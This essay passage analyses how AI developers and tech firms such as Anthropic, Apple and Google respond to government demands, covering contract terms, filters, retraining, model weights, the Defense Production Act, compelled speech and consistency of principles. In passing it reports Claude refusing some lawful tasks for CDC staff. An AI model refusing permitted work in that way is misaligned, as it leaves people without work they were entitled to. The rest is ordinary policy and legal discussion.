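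The encryption argument also fails for a filter that the developer switches off for one customer. The developer can apply different filters to different accounts, so Google could let an army planner ask about explosives while still blocking the same question in the public version of Gemini. Someone who stole the planner's login would also get the looser version, which is the kind of risk Apple described. But Google could close the account, leaving the thief with only the answers already received.

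Retraining is a closer case because it produces new weights that someone could steal. Still, Anthropic supplied Claude Gov to the government while selling a stricter model to everyone else, so a developer can evidently keep a looser version separate. A thief who could reach the looser model could probably also reach the ordinary one and then retrain it.

A concession to one customer can still do harm. Apple was worried about other iPhone owners, but most of the people at risk from a military model are not its users. A government that used one unfiltered model to watch its whole population could harm millions of people even if no one else ever obtained the model. A developer that objects to this use should say so directly, because the encryption argument is about a different danger.

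The argument that a compelled tool could leak and be reused is stronger for model weights than it was for phones. The software the FBI wanted from Apple would have needed Apple's signature to run on another phone, and Apple could have changed its operating system afterwards to close the hole. Weights need no signature, and the developer cannot update a copy that someone else controls. Since the weights of a leading open model fit on a portable drive, one careless or disloyal contractor could leak a model of similar size.

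Governments keep some secrets for decades, so a leak is not certain, and a leaked model matters less once anyone can download a better one. But the developer cannot make the effects of a leak fade faster, and it cannot get the weights back if the government breaks the agreement or a later government abandons it. By contrast, it could accept a looser contract or filter for a year as an experiment.

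### "We cannot do it"

Before delivery, an AI developer can rarely claim, as BlackBerry did over corporate email in India, that it is unable to comply. It can delete a clause, turn off a filter it runs, and copy a file. It can also retrain a model, as developers do whenever they prepare a new version.

A developer cannot promise the exact result of retraining. Training changes how a model tends to behave, so a retrained model might still refuse some lawful tasks, as Claude did with staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or get worse at something else. This uncertainty is a reason to test the new model carefully, but it does not prevent the developer from starting work.

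The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's ability to change its models against it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use this ability to block work that the department considered authorised. BlackBerry's lack of keys gave it two advantages that Anthropic did not have. It could answer India's demand by saying it had no keys, and nobody could accuse it of misusing them.

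A developer loses some abilities after it delivers a model, but this doesn't help it keep its limits in place. When encryption prevents Apple from reading a customer's data, police can't get the data from Apple either, whereas Anthropic's lack of access to installed models restricts only Anthropic.

A developer that refuses a demand before delivery has to say that it "will not" comply, as Apple did when it reworded its policy on locked iPhones.

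### What a precedent would consist of

Apple warned that foreign governments would soon demand the tool the FBI wanted. The precedent would have included the software itself, and once that existed, Apple could no longer have told another government that it had nothing to hand over.

Most AI demands involve no such object, and governments have made them without a precedent. China imposed its rules on generative AI in 2023, well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Regulators pursued X because of what Grok was producing, and nobody suggested that xAI had made a similar concession elsewhere. Agreeing to one government's demand probably does little to cause the next one.

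Accepting one government's demand can make the next harder to refuse, as RIM found when the Emirates said they wanted only the access that other states already had. Similarly, if an AI developer accepts one government's contract wording, another government could ask for the same wording. This is a problem with "any lawful use", which permits whatever the customer's own law permits. If a developer accepted that phrase for the United States and then for a country whose law allows the police to track a religious minority, the same wording would allow the model to be used against that minority.

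The developer could avoid this with a rule about which governments it serves. Amodei's February 2026 statement contains the beginnings of one in its reference to using AI to defend "the United States and other democracies". Such a rule would have been difficult for Apple, which sells phones to the public almost everywhere, including in countries whose governments it may distrust. No AI developer has to sell to a foreign army. The warning about other governments is therefore weaker for military contracts than for consumer products such as ChatGPT, where a government can demand changes as a condition of access to its public.

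Weights are again different because, if one government had a copy, an ally could ask for its own, and the developer could no longer reply that its weights never leave its control. A hostile government could try to steal the copy, and each new holder would give it another target.

The precedent might matter more at home than abroad. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy specialist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in February that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies how far the government would go to force changes to their products. That is plausible but hard to check against what rivals did, because OpenAI reached its agreement on the day the penalty was announced and Google may have wanted the Pentagon's business anyway. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, with its broad reading of "manipulate", is also a legal precedent.

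### Too unreliable, for now

AI developers can argue that their technology does not work well enough for some government uses, an argument nobody makes in defense of encryption. Amodei wrote that some uses lie outside "what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and civil liberties groups supporting Anthropic quoted this line to the court in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026).

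The argument mainly supports keeping a contractual ban on a particular use. It also gives some support to keeping a filter, because a model that sometimes misjudges requests needs a separate check. It applies less to weights, except that a customer with its own copy of the model is left with that version's mistakes unless it accepts a newer one.

An objection based on a model's unreliability lasts only until the model becomes reliable enough. If a model that picks out military vehicles in drone footage mistakes one lorry in ten for a missile launcher, its developer has an excellent reason to keep it away from weapons. But if a later version makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers who do the job now, the developer has to drop the objection or find another one.

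A developer that relies on this argument should say beforehand what would change its mind, such as an error rate in realistic tests or a form of human oversight. Without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether a firm that drops its objection has seen better results or has given in to pressure. The customer would also have reason to suspect that the developer will never be satisfied.

Reliability would be a particularly bad argument to rely on alone against surveillance. A model that could accurately sort through every message in a country would satisfy the reliability objection, but it would be more dangerous to the people under surveillance than an inaccurate one. Anthropic's argument about the gap in surveillance law would still apply as models became more reliable.

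The Pentagon can also argue that if nobody can predict Claude well enough to trust it with a weapon, a commander may wonder whether to trust it with anything important. A Lawfare analysis that found serious legal problems with the designation still conceded that, from the government's side, Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability. Anthropic's best reply is that a mistake with a weapon, such as a strike on the wrong lorry, can't be undone, whereas an officer can correct a bad estimate of how much fuel a convoy needs.

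### What the Defense Production Act lets the government order

These arguments concern whether a developer has good reason to refuse. The separate question of whether the law allows it to refuse came up when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026.

Title I, the relevant part of the Defense Production Act, contains two powers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that one requires a firm to fill the government's order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. It would have done little for the Pentagon, which already had Claude and was complaining about the terms.

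The other power goes further, letting the president make a firm accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. During the coronavirus pandemic, two administrations used the broader powers to direct medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to where the country needed them.

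An order to build a changed model would be something new. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asks of each demand whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that they can make a company accept a contract for something it does not normally produce. Baker disagrees, and thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it intended to give them that power. The regulations tend to support his view, because by default a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can remove that protection by directing otherwise.

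The four demands fare differently under this test:

- **Contract terms.** The government can say that Claude without the bans is the same product on different terms. Anthropic can say that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording about conditions arguably tilts this one towards the government.
- **Filters.** Much depends on what the developer already sells. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything, so a version without a working filter existed. OpenAI said it would not supply the Pentagon with its safeguards off, so it could argue that the government was asking for something new.
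- **Retraining.** A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts have recently been sceptical when officials find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and the Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs partly on that ground.
- **Weights.** They already exist, which helps the government, although a developer that has never sold its weights could say that they are not an item it supplies.

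If that analysis is right, the law may protect a developer most against orders to retrain a model and less against orders to hand over the weights, which is the concession the developer can't undo.

In the Apple case, the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in other laws, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly gives the government power to compel companies. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI did. But he also thinks judges might resist making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

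Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, were more critical. They called the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, from an administration that had promised to deregulate. That seems overstated, since the government never issued an order. But their distinction between making a firm sell what it has and telling it how to design the product is useful, because the first power is much more familiar. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* also reported that some experts considered such a use of the law unprecedented.

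The president would also have had to justify the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These requirements fit aluminium better than software, because one customer's use of software doesn't leave less for others, although it does take up computing capacity. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The government could have answered that replacing Claude on classified networks would take time, and judges often defer to such claims.

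A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president declares national emergencies himself, so this might not restrain him much. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap budget bill, extended them to 11 December. The president signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Any threat after 11 December would depend on Congress renewing the act again.

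A firm that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, because disobeying is a crime. Courts can sometimes respond within days. This would be a reasonable way to fight an order to retrain a model, since training and testing take time and the firm could stop if the court suspended the order. It would work poorly against an order to hand over weights, because the government could already have the model by the time the court ruled.

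Baker also observed that officials can sometimes get what they want without using a power, simply because it might exist, but this did not happen with Anthropic.

### Is a changed model compelled speech?

Apple argued that an order to write code would compel it to speak, and the government replied that nobody would ever read the code. That reply is weaker for a chatbot, whose output is largely words that people read. In a joint brief, the free speech group FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others argued that people at Anthropic had shaped what Claude expresses, and that the Pentagon's demand would have made the company change its point of view.

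They relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that some of the ways social media platforms select and arrange posts are protected expression. *Does the First Amendment protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same comparison with AI and suggests that an order to remove safeguards might count as compelled speech. But Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far the principle extends, and he considers it unsettled whether it covers AI training.

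*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) discusses *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples when she disagreed with the message. The argument depended on the websites being custom work rather than a ready-made package that anyone could buy. On that distinction, a model retrained to the Pentagon's order would be custom work. An existing model sold on looser terms, and perhaps a copy of existing weights, would be closer to the ready-made package. Here too, the speech objection would be strongest against retraining.

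There are good reasons to doubt that the compelled-speech argument would succeed even there. An officer who reads an intelligence summary written by Claude doesn't take it for Anthropic's opinion, whereas a wedding website at least expresses celebration of a marriage. Some of what a model does, such as marking a vehicle in drone footage, is also closer to the work of a sensor than to speech.

A firm may not need to show that its model's behaviour is its own speech. Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, which does not require a court to decide that question. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), on the blog Dorf on Law, argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not in itself punishing speech, but finds evidence of punishment for speech in officials' statements, including Trump's description of Anthropic as a "WOKE COMPANY".

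The speech argument also applies as broadly to models as it did to Apple's code. A company could raise it against an order to stop Grok undressing real people in pictures as well as against an order to make Claude help with surveillance. Judges could still uphold the Grok order, since the First Amendment allows some compulsion when the reasons are strong enough. To do so, they would have to ask whom each change protects and whom it exposes.

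## Rules that could make a mixed record consistent

Critics who accuse a firm of hypocrisy argue from its record and rarely ask whom a change protects and whom it exposes. In 2016 the Justice Department cited what Apple had done for China. In 2021 Michael Caster, who ran the Asia digital programme at the free expression group ARTICLE 19, made the same comparison from the opposite side, writing that Apple had done in China "precisely what it has elsewhere called unacceptable".

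### The hypocrisy argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The firm made a similar change for another government.
2. No relevant difference separates that case from this one.
3. The firm therefore does not hold the principle it cites for refusing.
4. It should therefore drop its refusal.

Caster would reject the last step. He wanted Apple to behave in China as it had in California, or perhaps to leave, while the Justice Department wanted it to comply in California too. If a firm treats two identical cases differently, it has probably made a mistake in one of them, but comparing them can't show which.

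Whether two changes are similar depends on how the critic describes them. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had called a backdoor into the iPhone unacceptable. In China, Apple moved iCloud keys it already held. Caster linked the two by quoting the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which had written that Beijing requires companies to maintain "backdoors or key escrows" (keys kept where a government can get at them). If the change is described as letting a government reach customers' data, the cases look alike, and a person under investigation would care about little else. If it is described as writing software to defeat Apple's own security, only the FBI's demand fits. Both the critic and the firm need to explain why their description is the one that matters.

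A firm can consistently treat cases differently when they differ in relevant ways, such as whether officials could reuse a tool on other people or whether a judge reviews each request. It can also change its policy as it learns from experience. Google censored its search results in 2006 and refused to in 2010, and the Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics* attributes the change equally to worsening censorship and to the risk to dissidents whose Gmail accounts hackers had targeted.

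A rule based on the penalty for refusing is harder to classify. Someone who lies to a gunman but not to a tax inspector has not given up on honesty, so a severe enough penalty may excuse a concession. But a firm that uses this excuse admits that the concession was bad. Apple can't easily use it for its concessions in China, because it has said that it never compromised its users' security there.

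Inconsistency is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. A single unexplained concession may have been a mistake. A long run of concessions that all protect revenue is better evidence that the firm follows a commercial rule while claiming to follow a moral one.

Even a proven hypocrite may be right. O'Brien and Whelan, in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, observe that people use the accusation to deny the hypocrite "standing to speak". The philosophers Jessica Isserow and Colin Klein, whose view is summarised in a Prindle Institute article, similarly think hypocrites undermine their claim to moral authority. On these accounts, Apple might lose the right to lecture other companies about privacy because of its record in China. But what Apple later did in Guizhou could not change what the FBI's software would have done, or whether Apple's engineer was right that the tool could be moved to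 other phones.

A firm's record is relevant to what it says about its own convictions, so the Justice Department could fairly cite Apple's record in China when Apple called the order offensive to it.

The conclusion that the firm should drop its refusal is the weakest part of the argument. If the earlier concession was wrong and the refusal is right, dropping the refusal would be a second wrong. The conclusion would also make every concession permanent. Apple unlocked at least 70 iPhones before it questioned the law behind the orders, and Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations. If those decisions obliged the firms to go further, a concession to one government would entitle all the others to the same, and a careful firm would refuse even harmless requests to avoid setting a precedent.

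### Seven candidate rules

A firm accused of inconsistency can defend itself better by naming a rule that separates the changes it refused from those it accepted. The table lists seven possible rules, and the last column gives a decision that a firm following each rule would not have made.

| Rule | What it forbids | Case that fits best | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey local law everywhere | Defying a valid order | Apple removes WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from its Chinese store | Apple reportedly refuses to install India's security app |
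| Give every government the same answer | Special terms for one state | BlackBerry refuses access to corporate email in India and Pakistan | Apple builds a separate key-storage system for China |
| Hand over what is held, build nothing new | Writing new tools for access or control | Apple gives the FBI iCloud data but refuses to write software | Apple refuses to unlock Jun Feng's phone, which it already could |
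| Accept changes confined to one country | Changes that affect users elsewhere | Google removes links only from the national version of its search engine | Apple's Chinese store restrictions follow customers abroad |
| Withdraw rather than build | Weakening a product while still selling it as secure | Apple withdraws Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom | BlackBerry builds an interception system for India |
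| Refuse only grave harm to rights | Taking part in serious abuses | Anthropic refuses mass surveillance of Americans | Apple moves iCloud keys to China |
| Refuse only unsafe uses | Uses the product can't perform reliably | Anthropic refuses fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic refuses surveillance even by a reliable model |

A firm whose rule is to obey local law doesn't have to judge governments. The rule also doesn't justify doing more than a government orders, as Apple's managers reportedly did when they blocked apps to avoid criticism. But it lets each government decide how much protection its own citizens get. It also gives little guidance on contracts. No law required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the company could have signed or refused without breaking the rule.

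If a firm gives every government the same answer, a government can't easily use the firm's concession to another state as leverage, because the firm must make any concession to all of them. BlackBerry could follow this rule for corporate email, but it is too crude for most products. xAI, for example, would have to give the same reply to a government that wants Grok to stop undressing real people in images and to one that wants it to stop criticising the king.

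The rule against building anything new worked well for Apple in San Bernardino, but it distinguishes demands by the engineering they require, not the harm they do. Taken literally, it would stop xAI from adding a filter to protect people in photographs, since the filter would be a new tool. Forbidding only new tools that weaken someone's protection would easily fix this. The other half of the rule, that a firm hands over whatever it already holds, is a bigger problem for AI developers because it covers their models' weights. An AI firm following the rule would refuse to retrain a model for a government but give that government the weights it needs to retrain the model itself.

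Confining a change to one country protects users elsewhere but not users in that country. Firms also find this hard to do. Caster reported that a customer who logs in to the App Store with a Chinese Apple ID sees the censored selection even in Paris or New York. And the rule can't explain why Apple refused the security app in India, which would have affected only Indian iPhones.

Withdrawal is honest, since customers can see that a feature is missing. Caster described another example from June 2021, when Apple announced a privacy feature for its Safari browser that would help people mask their browsing. Apple said it would not offer the feature in China, Belarus, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and several other countries. It built no backdoor for any of those governments, but the people who most needed the feature didn't get it. A firm could follow this rule faithfully while protecting only people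 who live under mild governments.

Refusing only changes that cause grave harm comes closest to what most critics care about, provided that the firm can define "grave". The United Nations human rights office, in its guide to the UN's principles for business, judges severity by how serious the impact is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Mass surveillance is severe by all three measures. Losing an optional security setting is less serious for most people, but a journalist can't undo the harm once the police have read her notes. Apple's decision to move its Chinese users' encryption keys to China is harder to classify. No known case shows the state using the keys against a dissident, but Shi Tao was imprisoned after Yahoo disclosed his information, which shows how grave the result could be. A firm that judges gravity for itself may also find harm grave mainly where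 refusing costs it little.

The safety rule suits a supplier that knows its product better than the customer does. It accounts for Anthropic's limit on weapons but not its limit on surveillance.

No single rule fits any of these firms' records, but a firm may follow several, as long as it says which one takes priority. Most of Apple's decisions fit three rules, in order of priority: it obeys valid orders to remove apps or hand over data it holds, it does not build new ways into its products, and it withdraws a feature if a government insists on a way in. Its refusal over Feng's phone also fits, if Apple really believed the order was unlawful. The custom key-storage system in China fits only if it is as strong as Apple says. Apple's reported blocking of apps without an order does not fit.

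If this reading is right, Apple mostly doesn't contradict itself, but it can still be criticized because none of the three rules limits how much harm it will accept from an order that requires nothing new. Anthropic's two limits, by contrast, name uses the company won't support, but they don't cover how it would treat the many other demands a government might make.

### What the UN and industry standards ask

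Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should look for ways to honour the rights. Under the official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, they should do so "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show what they tried.

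A company can carry out this duty in different ways. Apple's court fight in California and its narrower limits in China, such as refusing bulk requests, could both fulfill it, provided that Apple did as much in each country as conditions there allowed.

The UN office's guide also distinguishes laws that *require* a company to harm someone's rights from laws that merely allow it. Only a requirement creates a real conflict. Where the law is just weak, the company should follow the higher international standard. Apple could therefore claim a conflict over WhatsApp, which the regulator had ordered it to remove, but not over apps that its managers blocked on their own initiative. The distinction also helps Anthropic, which complained that American law failed to forbid some surveillance, not that the law required it.

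The guide advises companies to establish exactly what the law requires, ask officials to clarify it, perhaps challenge it, and consult the people whose rights are at stake, though it offers no "blueprint" for real conflicts. Apple's 2018 decision to leave iCloud on by default in China fits the first piece of advice poorly, because no law required that default.

The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" is open to interpretation. Nothing physically prevented Apple from leaving China, but few boards would consider it, so leaving was possible in one sense and not in another. Caster quotes Apple's policy, which promises to respect national law "while seeking to respect the principles of internationally recognized human rights". That wording closely follows Principle 23, so Apple and its critic can cite the same standard against each other.

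Technology firms, campaign groups, investors and academics formed the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. *The GNI Principles* ask members to "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm that government demands do to free expression and privacy. Under the GNI's *Implementation Guidelines*, a member should insist on a written legal basis, read each demand narrowly, and consider limiting its compliance to users in the country concerned. When it removes content, it should tell users why and on whose authority. Google's 2006 notices in China would have met only part of that standard, because they cited local law without naming who had applied it.

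The guidelines accept that fighting every demand is "neither practical nor desirable". A member may pick its cases by their severity, cost, chance of success and likely benefit, among other criteria. This partly answers a 9to5Mac columnist's complaint that Apple resists only governments it expects to back down. A firm with limited resources has good reason to sue where it might win. But that does not justify giving in elsewhere without trying anything short of a lawsuit, and choosing cases this way gives the least help to people in countries with the weakest courts.

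The initiative also asks members not to make *voluntary* agreements that limit users' rights in ways its principles forbid. A firm that signs one to win business can't say that a government forced it to. This rule could apply to some deals with governments, but most of the initiative's commitments concern users of public communications services, not people whom a military AI model might harm.

Independent assessors review each member of the Global Network Initiative every two years, but the initiative keeps individual results confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a firm treated similar demands alike. The members it has listed include Google, Microsoft and Facebook but not Apple. eWeek's *The Global Network Initiative Balances Freedoms and Business Needs* reports that some campaign groups refused to sign up, partly because the rules do not demand civil disobedience. The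 article argues that no company would have joined if the rules had demanded it, because companies that couldn't obey local law couldn't do business in repressive countries.

BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists more options for firms facing conflicting laws, including complying in a different way, delaying, leaving, and what it calls "responsible non-compliance". Apple used two of the institute's options in the United Kingdom when it withdrew the encryption setting and went to the tribunal.

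### Dworkin and the checkerboard

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection to splitting the difference on matters of principle. He attacked what he called checkerboard laws, which treat similar cases differently on arbitrary grounds because lawmakers wanted to give each side something. Besson's *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* (2003) gives the example of a law that lets only women with blue eyes have abortions. Opponents of abortion would save some of the lives they want to protect, and supporters would win the right for some women, but Dworkin thought we would prefer either side's complete solution to the mixture. He accepted that people who disagree about justice may compromise over which scheme to adopt, but he thought the scheme itself should not be a compromise.

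A record like Apple's can look arbitrary. Its customers have the same interest in keeping their notes private, but Apple protects those notes better for customers registered in some countries than in others. If privacy is a human right, as Cook has said, nationality seems no better a reason than eye colour for protecting some customers less.

Apple can find a partial reply in Besson's view that an exception is principled if it follows from an independent principle. An inheritance tax, for example, can respect both the freedom to dispose of property and the ideal of equal resources by taking some of an estate but not most of it. Apple's independent principle would be respect for each country's authority to make its laws. That can justify removing an app in China because a Chinese regulator ordered it, but it is a much weaker justification for hiding the app from the same customer in Paris.

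Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, thinks Dworkin misdiagnosed what is wrong with his imagined law permitting abortions to women born on even days of the month. In Marmor's view, the law is bad because nobody has a good reason for the distinction, and we don't need an ideal of coherence to see this. Lawmakers sometimes do have a good reason to draw an arbitrary line, such as the birth date that determines who can vote in the next election. Marmor also distinguishes conflict from contradiction. Someone who wants both clean rivers and new jobs will sometimes have to choose between them, but does not hold contradictory beliefs.

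Marmor's version gives a fairer test for firms. If Apple values both privacy and obeying the law, those values will sometimes conflict, as they will at any firm with more than one value. To show a contradiction, a critic needs to find two decisions that no reasonable weighing of those values could produce together.

His wider case against demanding coherence is less helpful to firms. He argues that legislatures serve people who reasonably disagree about morality, so we should not expect their laws to express a single moral outlook. A company has one board that can adopt one policy, so it can't use disagreement among voters to excuse an incoherent record.

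Insisting on uniform treatment could also leave some customers worse off without helping anyone. If Apple can't protect its Chinese customers' backups, it could make its policy look consistent by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from everyone. In politics, citizens might accept a worse law to keep the state from treating some of them as less important. But it is hard to see why customers in Canada should accept weaker encryption for the same reason, when the Chinese government, not Apple, wrote the law that caused the difference.

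### Margalit and compromises to refuse at any price

Some concessions may be wrong even if they fit the rest of a firm's record. In a pair of lectures, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) called a compromise "rotten" if one should not accept it "come what may". A review quoted on the publisher De Gruyter Brill's site for his later book gives his definition as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime", and Commonweal explains that he means a regime of cruelty and humiliation. He thinks one such clause ruins the whole agreement, like "a cockroach in the soup" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*).

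Margalit's main example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks the agreement was rotten because of who signed it. If Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Germany's earlier democratic republic, had asked for the same land so that its German inhabitants could govern themselves, his argument might have been flawed, but accepting it would not have been shameful.

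This gives some support to a firm that answers two governments differently when they ask for the same thing. A consistent rule can take into account which government is asking. A company might store its encryption keys in Denmark but refuse to store them in China, although the engineering would be identical. Dario Amodei's wish to defend democracies with AI suggests a similar distinction.

Few of the demands in these disputes come near Margalit's standard. He wrote about compromises between groups and states, and he reserved "radical evil" for a movement that rejected the idea of shared humanity. He also warned that people preoccupied with the Munich agreement tend to see other disputes as repeats of it, as the British prime minister Anthony Eden did when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. The strongest case for applying the idea to Apple would start with Caster's complaint that its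 store carries apps by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which the United States has sanctioned over crimes against humanity against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Even then, a critic would have to show that the apps or the iCloud agreement help to maintain that treatment, not just that Apple does business under the government responsible.

Margalit's account of who was harmed by the Munich agreement applies more widely. Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the agreement, and Britain and France accepted a compromise that harmed it. When a technology firm settles with a government, the harm often falls in the same way on the firm's customers or on strangers. The firm may call the result a reasonable middle course because its own losses were moderate.

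Most concessions by technology firms are probably "dirty" compromises, which are less dramatic than rotten ones. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls a compromise dirty if someone ought to make it despite the wrong it involves, and sets rotten compromises aside. In *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, Brenkert uses the example of Google in China to consider a similar possibility, that businesses may have to give up some important principles to protect others. A firm in that position can be consistent even though it has done something wrong. It should presumably admit the wrong and look for ways to reduce it, which is hard to do while insisting, as Apple has, that nothing was compromised.

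### Staying or leaving

Firms that accept restrictions usually argue that a limited service is better than none. Google said this when it began to censor its Chinese results, as did Apple about iCloud. *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (2021), a blog post that collected reactions to the New York Times investigation, quotes a version of the argument from John Gruber, who writes about Apple. Gruber thought Apple could either store Chinese data under the government's ultimate control or refuse, lose iCloud in China and probably see its devices banned. He asked what he would want if he were a Chinese citizen who liked iPhones, and suggested that Apple, despite its concessions, might still offer some of the most private technology available there.

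The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts with Internationally Recognized Human Rights* reports a longer-term version of this case from some of the initiative's members, who believe they can do more for human rights by being present in difficult countries than by staying away. The initiative asks firms to assess whether a particular service would endanger or empower its users, now and later, because some services carry more risk than others. It does not tell firms to enter or leave. Google's 2006 decision to offer search in China but keep Gmail out is an example of that approach.

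On the other side, *Internet Companies and the Great Firewall of China* concludes that a socially responsible company must not help authoritarian states censor. Another Prindle Institute article, on Google's possible return to China, rejects the excuse that the censorship would happen with or without Google. It argues that Google would knowingly profit from the rules and, unlike a local business, did not need the Chinese market to survive.

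*Business Responsibility for Freedom of Expression* defends a place for shareholders in the decision and says the human rights picture is more complicated than Google's critics allow, but it does not recommend a return to China. It argues that Google failed its shareholders when it left in 2010, and that the same thing would almost certainly happen again because free speech there is now worse.

A firm usually has more options than Gruber suggested. Readers of the blog post pointed out that Apple could have sold iPhones in China without iCloud, or let customers back up to a device at home. The blogger doubted that this would solve much, because so many apps depend on iCloud. Still, a firm that compares its concession only with total withdrawal will make the concession look better than it is.

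A more serious objection is that the argument can excuse any concession, because it sets no point at which the firm should leave. Suppose a service has ten protections and a government demands the removal of one each year. Every year the remaining protections are better than nothing, so the firm has a reason to stay, and after ten years the service has none. By then the firm may be doing more harm than if it had left, because customers who still trust the brand will put things on their phones that they would never have given to a company they distrusted.

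The argument also depends on whose interests the firm counts. Gruber imagined a customer who wanted an iPhone. One reader replied that Gruber should ask Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong businessman who had stayed to protest and risked ending his days in prison, whether Lai was happy to be allowed to buy one. The gap between the customer's interests and other people's is wider for AI developers. A partly restricted model may be better than none for an army, but the people the army watches gain nothing from that. A developer that accepts a military contract has to argue instead that a rival would supply something worse. That may be true, but the argument sets no limit on which contracts the developer could accept.

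These objections show that a firm relying on the argument needs to name, in advance, a demand that would make it leave. BlackBerry had one in Pakistan, where it would not open its corporate customers' traffic. Google named none when it promised in 2006 to reconsider, and Apple has not publicly named one for China. The objections do not show that every firm should leave. Even when a company risks involvement in gross abuses, the UN office advises it to consider whether it can continue "with integrity" and to weigh how leaving would affect people's rights.

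## What makes a refusal credible

A firm can say in advance that it will refuse a particular demand, but customers and governments still have to decide whether to believe it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos for known images of child sexual abuse, and promised in writing to refuse if a government asked it to look for anything else. Apple decided to drop the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023).

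### How Apple's scanner would have worked

Other firms looked for abuse images by scanning every photo that customers stored on their servers. Apple wanted to learn about matching photos and nothing else. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) sets out a system for the United States with four steps:

1. Child safety organisations convert known abuse images into hashes, which are numbers that act as fingerprints. A photo keeps the same hash if someone crops it slightly or turns it black and white. Apple stores the hashes on every phone in a form that nobody can read.
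2. Before uploading a photo to iCloud Photos, the phone compares its hash with the stored ones. The encryption hides the result even from the phone, which attaches it to the upload.
3. Apple's servers can decrypt these results only if an account has more than a set number of matches, and even then they see only small copies of the matching photos.
4. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit.

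The third step splits a key into pieces, so that someone who needs ten pieces and has nine learns nothing. In a security review of the system, Apple (2021) reported that the matching software wrongly flagged three of 100 million ordinary photos. Apple assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million and planned a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

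Apple could not legally hold the original images, so it assumed that someone might add other pictures to the list by mistake or under pressure. It would include a hash only if at least two organisations working under different governments had supplied it. It would put the same list on every iPhone and publish a fingerprint of the list, so that customers could check that theirs was the official one. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, described another check, in which Apple's servers would compare the matching photos again using a different hash to catch innocent pictures that someone had altered to set off the scanner.

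### The promise and its critics

9to5Mac (2021) asked what would happen if a repressive government supplied Apple with pictures like Tank Man, the Tiananmen Square photograph that China censors. Apple's first answer was that it "will refuse any such demands". Later that month, in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple revised this to "would refuse such demands and our system has been designed to prevent that", and added that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". The new wording did not weaken the promise much, but Apple was now asking customers to rely on the system's design as well as on the company's word.

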